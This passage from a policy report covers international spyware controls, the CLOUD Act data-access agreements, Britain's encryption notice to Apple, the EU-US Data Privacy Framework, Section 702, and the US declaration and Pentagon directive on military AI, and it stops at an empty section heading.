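In October 2025 a group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars. The price was far below the roughly $500 million its lenders had once put in, according to CTech's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. NSO then appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman.

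American ownership would not settle the security concern. The sale needed approval from Israel's defence ministry, and NSO's spokesman said in SC Media's *US investment firm acquires NSO Group* that the headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel under Israeli supervision. NSO said the purchase had gone through, but Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) described its status as unclear in May 2026, when NSO was still on the blacklist. To be removed, NSO would normally have to convince the Commerce, State, Energy and Defense departments that it had stopped the conduct behind the listing and no longer posed a significant risk. A former Commerce official told the Post that all four would presumably agree if the administration wanted to do Israel a favour.

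### The immigration agency and Paragon

The clearest test of the executive order involves Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, which makes a phone-hacking tool called Graphite. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The Biden administration halted the contract in October, a week after it became public, to check whether it complied with the order, according to Access Now, a digital rights group.

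ICE revived the contract on August 30, 2025. The administration had dropped only the stop-work order on this contract. President Trump had not revoked the executive order, though the headline of Bloomberg's *ICE to Gain Access to Spyware After Biden Order Dropped* (2025) could suggest that he had.

By then, an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company in Virginia. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, said that this let ICE get around a ban on foreign-controlled spyware. That is only partly right. Foreign control matters under the order's security test, but the abuse test also applies to American vendors. Graphite had a problem under that second test because WhatsApp found in early 2025 that it had been used to target about 90 WhatsApp users, including journalists and activists. Italian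 prosecutors and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab confirmed that some of the targets were Italian journalists and activists.

Paragon said it ended its contracts with Italy's intelligence agencies after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether they had used its Graphite spyware on a journalist. The order tells US agencies to consider this kind of response. ICE could therefore have argued that Graphite passed the order's test, but it has not published its reasoning.

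On April 1, 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Democratic members of Congress that he had approved the use of a spyware tool against foreign terrorist organizations and fentanyl traffickers. Lyons did not name the tool but said he had certified that its use complied with the order. However, the order requires the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes ICE, to make that certification personally. Unless the secretary also certified the tool, ICE did not follow the procedure.

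Access Now takes the letter to mean that ICE used Paragon's product, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Procurement records show that the government closed out the contract on January 20, 2026. In May the department said ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or its new owner, but it would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through another supplier (NPR, *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). The news site 404 Media sued for a copy of the contract and received one with almost everything blacked out (*We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*).

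### Sanctions lifted and a coalition abandoned

On December 30, 2025, the Treasury removed three people tied to Intellexa from its sanctions list. The Record's *Treasury removes sanctions for three executives tied to spyware maker Intellexa* identifies them as Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, sanctioned in September 2024, and Sara Hamou, sanctioned in March 2024. The Biden administration had called Harpaz a manager of one Intellexa company, Gambazzi the effective owner of two others, and Hamou a specialist in setting up offshore companies.

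The Treasury gave no reason in its public notice. An official told CyberScoop that the removal was part of "the normal administrative process" after a petition for reconsideration. Such petitions are routine, and sanctions are meant to end when people change their behaviour. But the Treasury published no evidence that these three had changed theirs, and in February 2026 a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with abuses of Predator. Bloomberg's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) rightly called the decision a partial reversal. Intellexa's founder, the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, was not among those removed.

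A week later, on January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the Freedom Online Coalition among them. The United States gave formal notice on February 10 in a letter to Switzerland, which chairs the coalition this year. The coalition said it regretted the withdrawal and remained open to working with Washington again.

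The spyware statement and the export code are not on the president's list. They are texts rather than organizations, and neither has a withdrawal procedure. The United States therefore appears to remain a signatory of the spyware statement, which commits it to the surveillance principles, even though it has left the coalition that wrote those principles.

| Measure | Where it stands |
| --- | --- |
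| Executive Order 14093 | Apparently in force: ICE claimed to comply with it in April 2026 |
| NSO's place on the Entity List | Still there in May 2026 |
| Intellexa sanctions | Lifted for three people, otherwise largely in place |
| Visa restrictions | Hard to tell, because the names are usually confidential |
| Export code and spyware statement | No formal US exit in the January 2026 order |
| Freedom Online Coalition | The United States has left |

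The administration has kept most of the formal measures, but a company deciding whether to sell to an abusive government will also consider how likely Washington is to use them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told NPR that "we're starting to see erosion". The Intellexa decision supports that view better than the Paragon contract, which the administration eventually closed.

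### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France lead a separate effort, the Pall Mall Process, which covers spyware, other hacking tools and hackers for hire. In February 2024, 35 nations signed its first declaration, according to Business Recorder's *Britain, France lead 35 nations agreement on controlling spyware, mercenary hackers*. The signatories called on governments to use these tools legally, responsibly and precisely, supervise them better, and be more open about their dealings with vendors.

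The United States backed the 2024 declaration. At a second conference, in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 governments endorsed a code of practice for states. The United States was not among the first, but the State Department said later that month that it would sign. Signing fits the Trump administration's general approach. The code is non-binding and assumes that governments will keep using these tools, so signing it commits the United States to little.

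The Pall Mall texts cover more countries than the American-led statement, including Italy and Greece, and companies took part in the talks. But they contain nothing as strict as Executive Order 14093, under which a vendor can lose a sale because of its record with other customers. If the United States stopped enforcing its rules, the Pall Mall Process would be a poor substitute, because neither Britain nor France has a blacklist as far-reaching as the American one.

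### Have the measures reduced sales or abuse?

Sandvine, a Canadian company that makes equipment for inspecting internet traffic, is the best evidence that a listing can change a company's behaviour. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in February 2024 because governments had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. The department removed it eight months later, citing reforms (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, 2024). By then the company had new owners and a board committee on human rights, and it said it would sell only in democratic countries (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

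The threat worked on Sandvine because it had a mainstream business to save. A company that sells only spyware, mostly to governments that don't care about American approval, has less reason to reform. Intellexa fits this description better. The security company Recorded Future reported that the infrastructure for its Predator spyware became largely inactive after the publicity and sanctions of early 2024, but much of it was back by September.

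Studies of the whole market describe who is in it better than how much they sell, because most contracts are secret. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, which shows how many companies any controls would have to cover. The next edition, *Mythical Beasts* (Messieh, 2025), identified 20 new American investors in spyware, for a total of 31. This finding is awkward for Washington because Americans were investing in the industry while US officials were trying to shrink it.

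The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) argues that current policies also miss brokers and resellers, which it calls "essential enablers and connectors" of the trade. An export official might approve a sale to a reseller in a respectable country without learning that the real customer is a security service in another country. The 2023 code tells governments to seek assurances against resale, but an assurance does little good if nobody knows who owns the reseller.

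Demand has not obviously fallen either. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that more than 80 countries had bought spyware or similar tools over the previous decade. In April 2026 it estimated that about 100 had access to such tools. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they don't prove growth. The measures seem to have hurt some well-known companies without doing much to reduce the number of governments that can hack a phone. There is no reliable count of victims, so nobody can say whether abuse would have been worse without the measures.

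### Do democracies exempt themselves?

Critics argue that the signatories use the kind of spyware they condemn others for using. The FBI tested Pegasus in 2020 and 2021, and The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite. The signatories of the spyware statement admit that misuse happens "by authoritarian regimes and in democracies", but leave each government to judge its own use. In Article 19's *Civil Society Joint Statement on the Use of Surveillance Spyware* (2024), a group of organizations called for a complete ban on the development and sale of spyware by private companies. They also asked the European Union to ban the use of any spyware so intrusive that no safeguards would be adequate.

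The governments reply that hacking a drug trafficker's phone with a judge's permission is different from hacking a journalist's. Criminals use encrypted apps, and police who can't read the messages in transit may have to get them from the phone. People familiar with NSO told The Washington Post that its spyware twice helped Mexico catch the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, though the newspaper could not confirm this. The Department of Homeland Security told NPR (2026) that its surveillance technology helps catch murderers and child sex offenders "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests".

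The distinction is sound in principle. Home searches are also very intrusive, and few people want to ban them all. But a search with a warrant leaves a record that a court can examine, and the owner usually finds out about it. The public doesn't know which spyware tool ICE uses, whether the agency uses it inside the United States, or whether its agents always get a warrant first. The department says it follows the Constitution, and it may well do so, but that is only an assurance, and the Freedom Online Coalition's principles call for more, including clear legal rules and independent review.

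Even perfect supervision of spyware use at home wouldn't address the effects of buying it. Maria Villegas Bravo of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, told NPR that American purchases support a market that foreign governments use to invade people's privacy. Spyware also depends on security flaws that phone makers haven't fixed, so every buyer is paying someone to keep those flaws secret. The abuse test in Executive Order 14093 partly addresses these problems by directing American money away from vendors whose customers abuse spyware. It would work better if other large buyers applied the same test, but the joint statement doesn't require them to.

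The order does not apply to the thousands of state and local police forces in the United States, and this gap may matter more in the long run. When NSO's new chairman talked of using ties to the Trump administration to repair the company's reputation, John Scott-Railton warned in Citizen Lab's *John Scott-Railton on New NSO Group Ownership* (2025) of "a silent spyware epidemic" and of police departments searching through Americans' lives. NSO would still need to overcome the blacklist's effect on its business and reputation, but a police department would not have to pass the order's tests to become a customer.

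Amirfar (2026) argues in *Tackling Spyware Abuse* that governments should work toward binding, enforceable rules. A treaty could require licences for brokers and give victims a way to sue, which none of the voluntary texts do. It would need agreement from governments that buy spyware, and preferably from Israel, which uses its control over NSO's exports as a diplomatic tool. The United States is leaving even a voluntary coalition, so its allies would probably have to start on a treaty without it.

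## Agreements on access to data held in another country

Police can get a suspect's messages without spyware if the company that stores them hands them over. But the company is often in another country, usually the United States, where the law generally forbids providers from giving the contents of communications to a foreign government. An American email service that received a British order for a user's emails could therefore be unable to obey both countries' laws.

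The older way around this is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government collects evidence for another. British police, for example, send their request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers ask an American court for a warrant. This can take many months, as *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* notes. As American internet companies grew, the department received far more requests than it could handle, and the data sometimes arrived too late to help, according to CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait at about ten months.

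The CLOUD Act of 2018 lifts the American ban for countries that meet certain standards on human rights and the rule of law and sign an executive agreement with the United States. Congress then has 180 days to block the agreement by joint resolution, which the president can veto. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the first such agreement in October 2019, and it took effect on October 3, 2022. It is legally binding, unlike the memorandums on AI testing.

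### How a British request reaches an American company

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (2019) sets out what has to happen when, for example, Britain's National Crime Agency wants to read the emails of a suspected cocaine smuggler in Liverpool who uses an American email service.

The suspected crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The agreement calls this "serious crime", but this includes theft, which has a maximum sentence of seven years in England. The agency must also name a specific person, account or device, so it can't ask for every email that mentions the port of Liverpool.

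A British agency that targets a smuggler must make reasonable efforts to check that the smuggler is neither American nor in the United States. The agreement forbids Britain to target US citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they are, or anyone on American soil. Britain also can't target the smuggler to learn about an American associate. British citizens get less protection, because the ban on American orders covers people in the United Kingdom but not Britons elsewhere. An American agency could therefore target a Briton living in Spain.

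The order is issued under British law. To read emails as they arrive, the agency needs an interception warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister issues the warrant, normally after approval by a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge. The agreement requires a judge or other independent authority to review or oversee the order, but this may happen as late as enforcement proceedings. It also requires a fixed time limit on interception and allows it only if a less intrusive method would not get the same information.

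The Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit checks the British warrant, certifies in writing that it complies with the US-UK agreement, and sends it to the provider. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs does the same for American orders, according to the department's *Landmark US-UK Data Access Agreement Enters Force* (2022). The process saves time mainly because no American judge or official has to see the British warrant before the company receives it.

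If the provider thinks the order breaks the agreement, perhaps because the account's owner seems to live in Miami, it can object to the Home Office and then to the Justice Department. If the department agrees, the agreement no longer covers that order. This safeguard depends on the provider spotting the problem, though it may know little about the investigation. The account's owner has no right to object under the agreement, because private individuals cannot enforce it.

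Otherwise the provider sends the emails straight to the Home Office unit. British officials must promptly review what they receive and seal or delete irrelevant material about Americans. They can't collect data at the US government's request, a rule meant to stop American agencies from using Britain to get around US courts. American prosecutors need British permission to introduce the data as evidence in a death penalty case, and British prosecutors need American permission if a case raises US concerns about free speech.

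### Over 20,000 requests in one direction and 63 in the other

The Justice Department gave Congress its first report on the agreement in November 2024. Richard Salgado, who formerly ran Google's department for law enforcement requests, reports in *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (2025) that by October 2024 Britain had sent American providers 20,142 requests and the United States had sent British providers 63.

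Some of the difference comes from where people keep their data. Few British companies have users around the world. Most of their customers are in the United Kingdom, and the United States can't target people there. Some British providers also hesitated to cooperate because they feared breaking data protection law, and the Justice Department complained that the British government had done little to reassure them.

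The agreement mainly opened a new form of access instead of speeding up an old one. Britain made all but 37 of its requests under the Investigatory Powers Act, and most of the requests under that act were wiretap orders, which can't be made through the older treaties. Britain kept sending treaty requests at the same rate, and the agreement has done little to reduce the Justice Department's workload.

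Britain says the agreement contributed directly to 368 arrests in the first half of 2024, the seizure of 94 firearms and 3.5 tons of drugs, and the identification of 41 threats to life. Nobody has published how many of the requests produced anything useful, and dividing arrests by requests would be misleading because one investigation can involve many requests. The report also doesn't give the number of Americans whose messages British officials collected because they were in contact with a target. Salgado wants the department to publish this kind of detail, and Congress would struggle to judge the agreement without it.

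### Australia has an agreement, the EU and Canada are still negotiating

Australia signed a similar agreement in December 2021, and it took effect in January 2024. These were still the only two agreements in June 2025, according to *Witness Statement of Richard Salgado and Exhibits* (Salgado, 2025), and the U.S. Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* has no signed text for any other country.

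The United States and the European Union announced talks in September 2019 and resumed them in March 2023. An agreement is harder for the EU than for Britain because it would have to work with the courts and police of 27 countries. The EU's own rules on electronic evidence, which began to apply in August 2026, also let a prosecutor in one member state order data directly from a provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever the data is. An American company could therefore face the same conflict of laws that the CLOUD Act was meant to remove. Canada began formal talks with the United States in 2022. Neither set of talks appears to have produced an agreement, so the EU and Canada still rely mainly on the older treaties to get the contents of messages.

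### Britain's secret order to Apple

An agreement on delivering data is of little use if the company can't read the data. By default, Apple holds the keys to most of the backups, photos and files that iPhone owners keep in iCloud, and can unlock them in response to a warrant. If a user turns on an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, the user's own devices create and keep the keys, and Apple stores only scrambled data that it can't unlock.

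In early 2025 the Home Office tried to preserve its access by giving Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act that makes a company maintain the ability to carry out warrants. The notice does not itself request anyone's data. The law forbids a company to reveal such a notice, but The Washington Post reported this one that February. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users the same month and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

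Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, concludes that Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the setting. That may be true for British accounts, but Salgado describes the demand as covering backups worldwide. If so, withdrawing the setting only in Britain would not have satisfied the demand.

The agreement's 17 articles don't mention encryption. Under the CLOUD Act, an agreement can neither require providers to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. Britain therefore can't use the agreement to make Apple build a way into encrypted backups, but the agreement doesn't stop Britain from trying to do so under its own law. If Apple kept the keys, the agreement would let it send readable backups directly to the Home Office.

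The ban on targeting Americans doesn't solve this problem, because it covers orders for data, and a notice about Apple's systems targets nobody in particular. Weakening those systems could expose Americans to hackers or other governments even if Britain never asked for an American's files. A provider's right to raise objections with the Justice Department also covers only orders for data, and Britain's secrecy rules can make it hard for a company to tell American officials about other demands.

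### How Washington responded

President Trump compared the British demand to something you hear about with China. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, expressed "grave concern" and ordered a legal review. On August 19, 2025, she announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" to Americans' encrypted data.

The settlement was narrower than it first seemed. On October 1 the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data. Two senior British government figures told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. The administration had apparently cared more about American users than about the principle of strong encryption.

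The United States had more leverage than it publicly used. Either government can end the agreement with a month's notice, or declare that it no longer covers a category of orders. Britain made about 320 requests for each American one, so it would lose far more if the agreement ended. But ending it would deprive British police of a source of evidence against violent criminals, and Salgado argues that doing so would be a mistake. He proposes instead that the two governments promise not to impose technical capability orders on each other's companies. That would address the problem directly, though a British government is unlikely to accept it without pressure.

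Congress has had less information than the White House. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson asked the tribunal for more openness. According to their letter, Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

### The tribunal's ruling and the case still to come

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate claim. The government argued that confirming the existence of a notice would damage national security. On November 19, the tribunal rejected that argument in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) and confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice.

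By then, secrecy had become hard to defend because American leaders had made public statements about the notice and The Times had published a report citing Home Office sources, as the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounts. The judges found that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They kept some details in private and closed judgments, and the notice's contents are still not public.

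They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. The British government compares its power to a judge's authority to allow a search of a criminal's home, and says the notice only requires Apple to maintain help it has given for years. Access to an individual account would still need a warrant. But a search warrant affects one home, while the notice led Apple to remove a protection from every British customer. Most customers never turned that protection on, so the loss falls mainly on people with the most reason to keep their data secret, including journalists as well as criminals.

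### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

The CLOUD Act is about police requests. Europeans have a separate complaint that American intelligence agencies may obtain data that companies move to the United States for ordinary business, such as payroll records and customer accounts. EU law lets data move freely only to countries whose protection is essentially equivalent to its own. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements for transfers to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems.

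The Data Privacy Framework, which is not a treaty, replaced them in July 2023. It rests partly on President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022, which limits American signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and on promises that companies make to the Commerce Department. It also depends on the European Commission's decision that the United States protects personal data adequately. More than 3,700 organizations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

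The executive order created a way to complain about surveillance. A German who suspects that the NSA unlawfully collected their emails can complain to a German data protection authority without proving that the collection happened. The complaint goes to a civil liberties officer in the US director of national intelligence's office, who investigates and can order a remedy. Either side can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the decision. Three judges from outside the government hear the case, and a special advocate with access to secret material represents the complainant's interests.

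The court can order an agency to delete data, but the complainant learns only that the review either found no violation or led to an appropriate remedy. This standard answer protects intelligence sources, but complainants can never find out whether they were right.

The court is part of the Justice Department, not the judiciary, and the attorney general created it by regulation. A president could therefore change or abolish the system without Congress. Doubts about the court's independence grew in January 2025, when President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the executive order had asked to review the complaints system every year. Only one member remained, too few for the board to make formal decisions. Two of the removed members sued and won at first, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

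### The Latombe case

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or other independent body. The General Court dismissed the case on September 3, 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It found that the attorney general could dismiss the review court's judges only for cause and that the review court's power to review bulk collection afterward was an adequate check.

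The General Court judged the Commission's decision by the facts of July 2023, before the board lost its members, so the ruling doesn't settle what has happened since. Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, where the case was still pending in November 2026.

The framework may face another legal challenge. In 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC punishes companies that break their promises under the framework, and the European Commission had relied on the FTC's independence. In July, Europe's data protection authorities asked the European Commission to review the framework, and in August Schrems said his legal team was drafting a new case.

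American and European officials told a conference in November that they saw no threat to the framework. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. That fairly describes the FTC's role, but Europeans are relying on American officials who can resist a president, and the Supreme Court has just made some of them easier to dismiss. If the framework fell, companies could still use other legal tools, such as standard contracts, but European courts would probably ask many of the same questions about American surveillance.

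### Section 702 has expired, but the collection continues

Much of the European concern is about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Since 2008 it has let American agencies make US providers hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a court order for each target. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this information (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

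Congress last renewed Section 702 in April 2024 for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. After a short extension, it expired on June 12, 2026. Collection continued because a special court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and the law lets existing approvals run to their end. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, says the current approval ends on March 17, 2027.

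If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target whose data they want from American providers. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Two senior Republican senators have suggested an executive order to fill the gap, "if necessary".

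The intelligence agencies want Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hope to add it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress meets with a Democratic majority that would probably reform it. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also favor acting before then. More than 25 civil society groups oppose using the defense bill. Negotiators had not settled the question as of mid-November.

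The main argument in Washington is about Americans whose messages the agencies collect because those people were in contact with a foreign target. The FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Officials said the number had "slightly increased" in 2025, but the rise was 34%. The total was still far below the 2022 level.

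The proposed warrant rules would not protect German or Japanese users, because they cover only searches for Americans' communications. Foreigners would gain much more if Section 702 stayed expired, because agencies would then need evidence against each person before collecting that person's communications from American providers. Europeans can still use the complaints system, which applies to American signals intelligence in general.

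### The OECD declaration of 2022

No treaty sets a common standard for all these kinds of access. The closest equivalent is the *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities*, adopted in December 2022 by the European Union and the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It covers both police and intelligence agencies, which is unusual because governments tend to keep national security out of privacy agreements.

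Under the declaration's seven principles, governments should have a legal basis for access, pursue legitimate aims, get approval suited to how intrusive the access is, handle data securely, be open about the rules, submit to independent oversight, and give people a remedy for violations. The declaration also covers orders to companies abroad, such as Britain's order to Apple, but it has no specific rule on weakening encryption.

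The principles describe what the signatories say they already do, so no government had to change its laws to sign. They don't clearly cover data that an agency collects without going through a company, for example by tapping a cable itself. No court or inspector checks compliance. The declaration is still useful as a statement of what democracies consider normal, and critics can quote it when a government falls short. Britain could argue that its warrants and tribunal satisfy the principles on approval and oversight, but the secrecy around the Apple notice is harder to reconcile with the principle on transparency.

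### What happens when AI reads the data

None of these texts has specific rules for an agency's AI analysis of lawfully obtained data. The US–UK agreement leaves most decisions about use to the law of the requesting country. If the National Crime Agency obtained ten years of the smuggler's stored emails, it could use an AI model to summarize them, list everyone the smuggler knew and guess who was involved.

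Under the existing limits, the data would still have to relate to a serious crime, and the agency could not add irrelevant messages from Americans to a general database, because it must seal or delete them. Unreviewed communications must stay on a secure system that only trained staff can access, so staff probably could not paste them into a public chatbot. But the agreement doesn't address whether an agency that used the emails to train a model would have to delete the model as well as the emails.

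AI also weakens a practical limit that the drafters could rely on, which was that investigators with 100,000 emails would read only some of them. A model can read them all quickly and draw conclusions about the health, politics or relationships of people who were never suspects. A judge who approves an order expecting a few detectives to look for drug deals may be approving a much more intrusive search. Section 702 has a similar weakness, since its search rules were written for queries and might not cover a model that analyses a target's whole correspondence and mentions an American in its summary.

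Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the use of surveillance powers, has announced a framework to help officials judge whether an AI model is a suitable and proportionate tool for an investigation (IPCO, 2025). The framework doesn't replace the legal test of proportionality, and it doesn't apply to American agencies that obtain data from British companies under the two countries' data access agreement.

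## The US-led declaration on military uses of AI

Armed forces also want AI to read large amounts of data. They use it to search drone video for targets, plan supplies and screen people for promotion, and some are starting to let weapons pick their own targets. In 2023 the United States proposed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a set of non-binding rules for these uses.

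American officials unveiled the first version of the declaration on February 16, 2023, in The Hague, at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, invited all states to join, according to IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military*. The United States then revised the text and opened it for endorsement in November. The revision dropped a measure on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

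Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements of the declaration on November 1, 2023. The total reached 54 by the following March, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and the State Department's list had 58 by late 2024. DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) quotes a Pentagon official as saying, "It's not just the usual suspects." Most of the endorsers are American allies, but Libya and the Dominican Republic also joined.

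China, Russia, India and Israel have not endorsed the declaration. Ukraine was also missing from the first list of endorsers, and DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that Israel and Ukraine did not endorse it because they were using AI in ongoing wars. That explanation fits Ukraine poorly, since it endorsed a similar text in 2026 while still at war.

### The measures, applied to a target-recognition system

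An army might buy software that marks vehicles that look like tanks in drone video, with an operator who reviews each mark and decides whether to strike. Nearly all of the declaration's ten measures affect how the army should build, buy or use this software. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) explains the measures most fully. Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon, and he and Jenks wrote their commentary partly to promote it.

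**Legal review.** The declaration says states should take "appropriate steps" to make sure their armies use AI software lawfully, which in war includes distinguishing soldiers from civilians. It gives legal review as an example, but training troops in the law of war also counts. States should also consider using AI to protect civilians, for instance by having the same software mark ambulances.

**Senior oversight.** Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with serious consequences, which would include this one. The measure doesn't cover use, so a general might approve the software for service and never hear about the strikes a lieutenant orders with it.

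**Bias.** Software trained mostly on desert video might mistake a snow-covered tractor for a tank. The army should try to minimize such errors. The measure covers only "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. Steene and Jenks give the example of promotion software that favours a branch short of officers.

**Training.** Operators should understand the software well enough to resist *automation bias*, the habit of trusting a machine without thinking. This matters even when the software seems accurate. Suppose the drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks, and the software catches 95% of the tanks but also marks 5% of everything else. It will mark 19 tanks and 49 other vehicles, so if an operator approves every mark, about 72% of the approvals will be wrong.

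The army should define what the software is for and test it for that purpose throughout its life. If commanders wanted to use the tank-spotter to pick out armed men in a city, they would have to define and test that as a new use. If the software keeps learning in service, the army should check that its safety features still work. The army's own staff should also be able to audit the software's data and methods. But Steene and Jenks make clear that this gives outsiders no right to see them, so an ally with troops on the same battlefield might never learn about the snow-covered tractors.

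**Safeguards and disengagement.** The army should be able to detect unintended behaviour, such as the software marking school buses, and respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" the system. Stronger safeguards are appropriate where a failure would do more harm.

The declaration leaves the hardest decisions to each state. It sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on what the army may target, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The army could connect the same software to a missile, remove the operator from the decision, and still plausibly claim to follow all ten measures if it had tested the new system, reviewed its legality, trained its staff and kept an off switch.

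### The Pentagon's own rules

Much of the declaration comes from existing American policy. The bias measure is based on one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and the measures on defined uses, testing and deactivation closely follow two others. The United States could therefore endorse the text without changing much of its own policy.

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued three weeks before the summit in The Hague. It defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The directive mainly determines which weapons need extra approval. It bans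 no type of weapon, although many people, including some inside the Pentagon, think it does, according to Lawfare.

The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be small. If an operator sends a missile after a particular column of tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it finds its own way to them. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, because the operator has not chosen a specific group of targets.

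Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keeps attacks within an intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. At the second, they examine the test results, the training, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

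Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks don't need this review if an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress has required the Pentagon to report each waiver, and the reasons for it, to its defense committees within 30 days.

The directive is much more specific than the declaration, and Pentagon staff have to follow it, but it covers only weapons. A program at headquarters that recommends targets to officers is probably not a weapon system under the directive, so it would not need the senior review. The declaration would still apply, since it covers all military AI. But the declaration doesn't contain the directive's phrase about human judgment over the use of force. Its closest provision is a requirement to train people to make "context-informed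 judgments".

Neither text makes it easy for outsiders to check how it is applied. Human Rights Watch (2023) recounts a briefing at which a Pentagon official would not say whether any weapon had ever gone through the 2012 version of the review. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version mainly clarified the process and added no major new limits.

### The order to rewrite the directive

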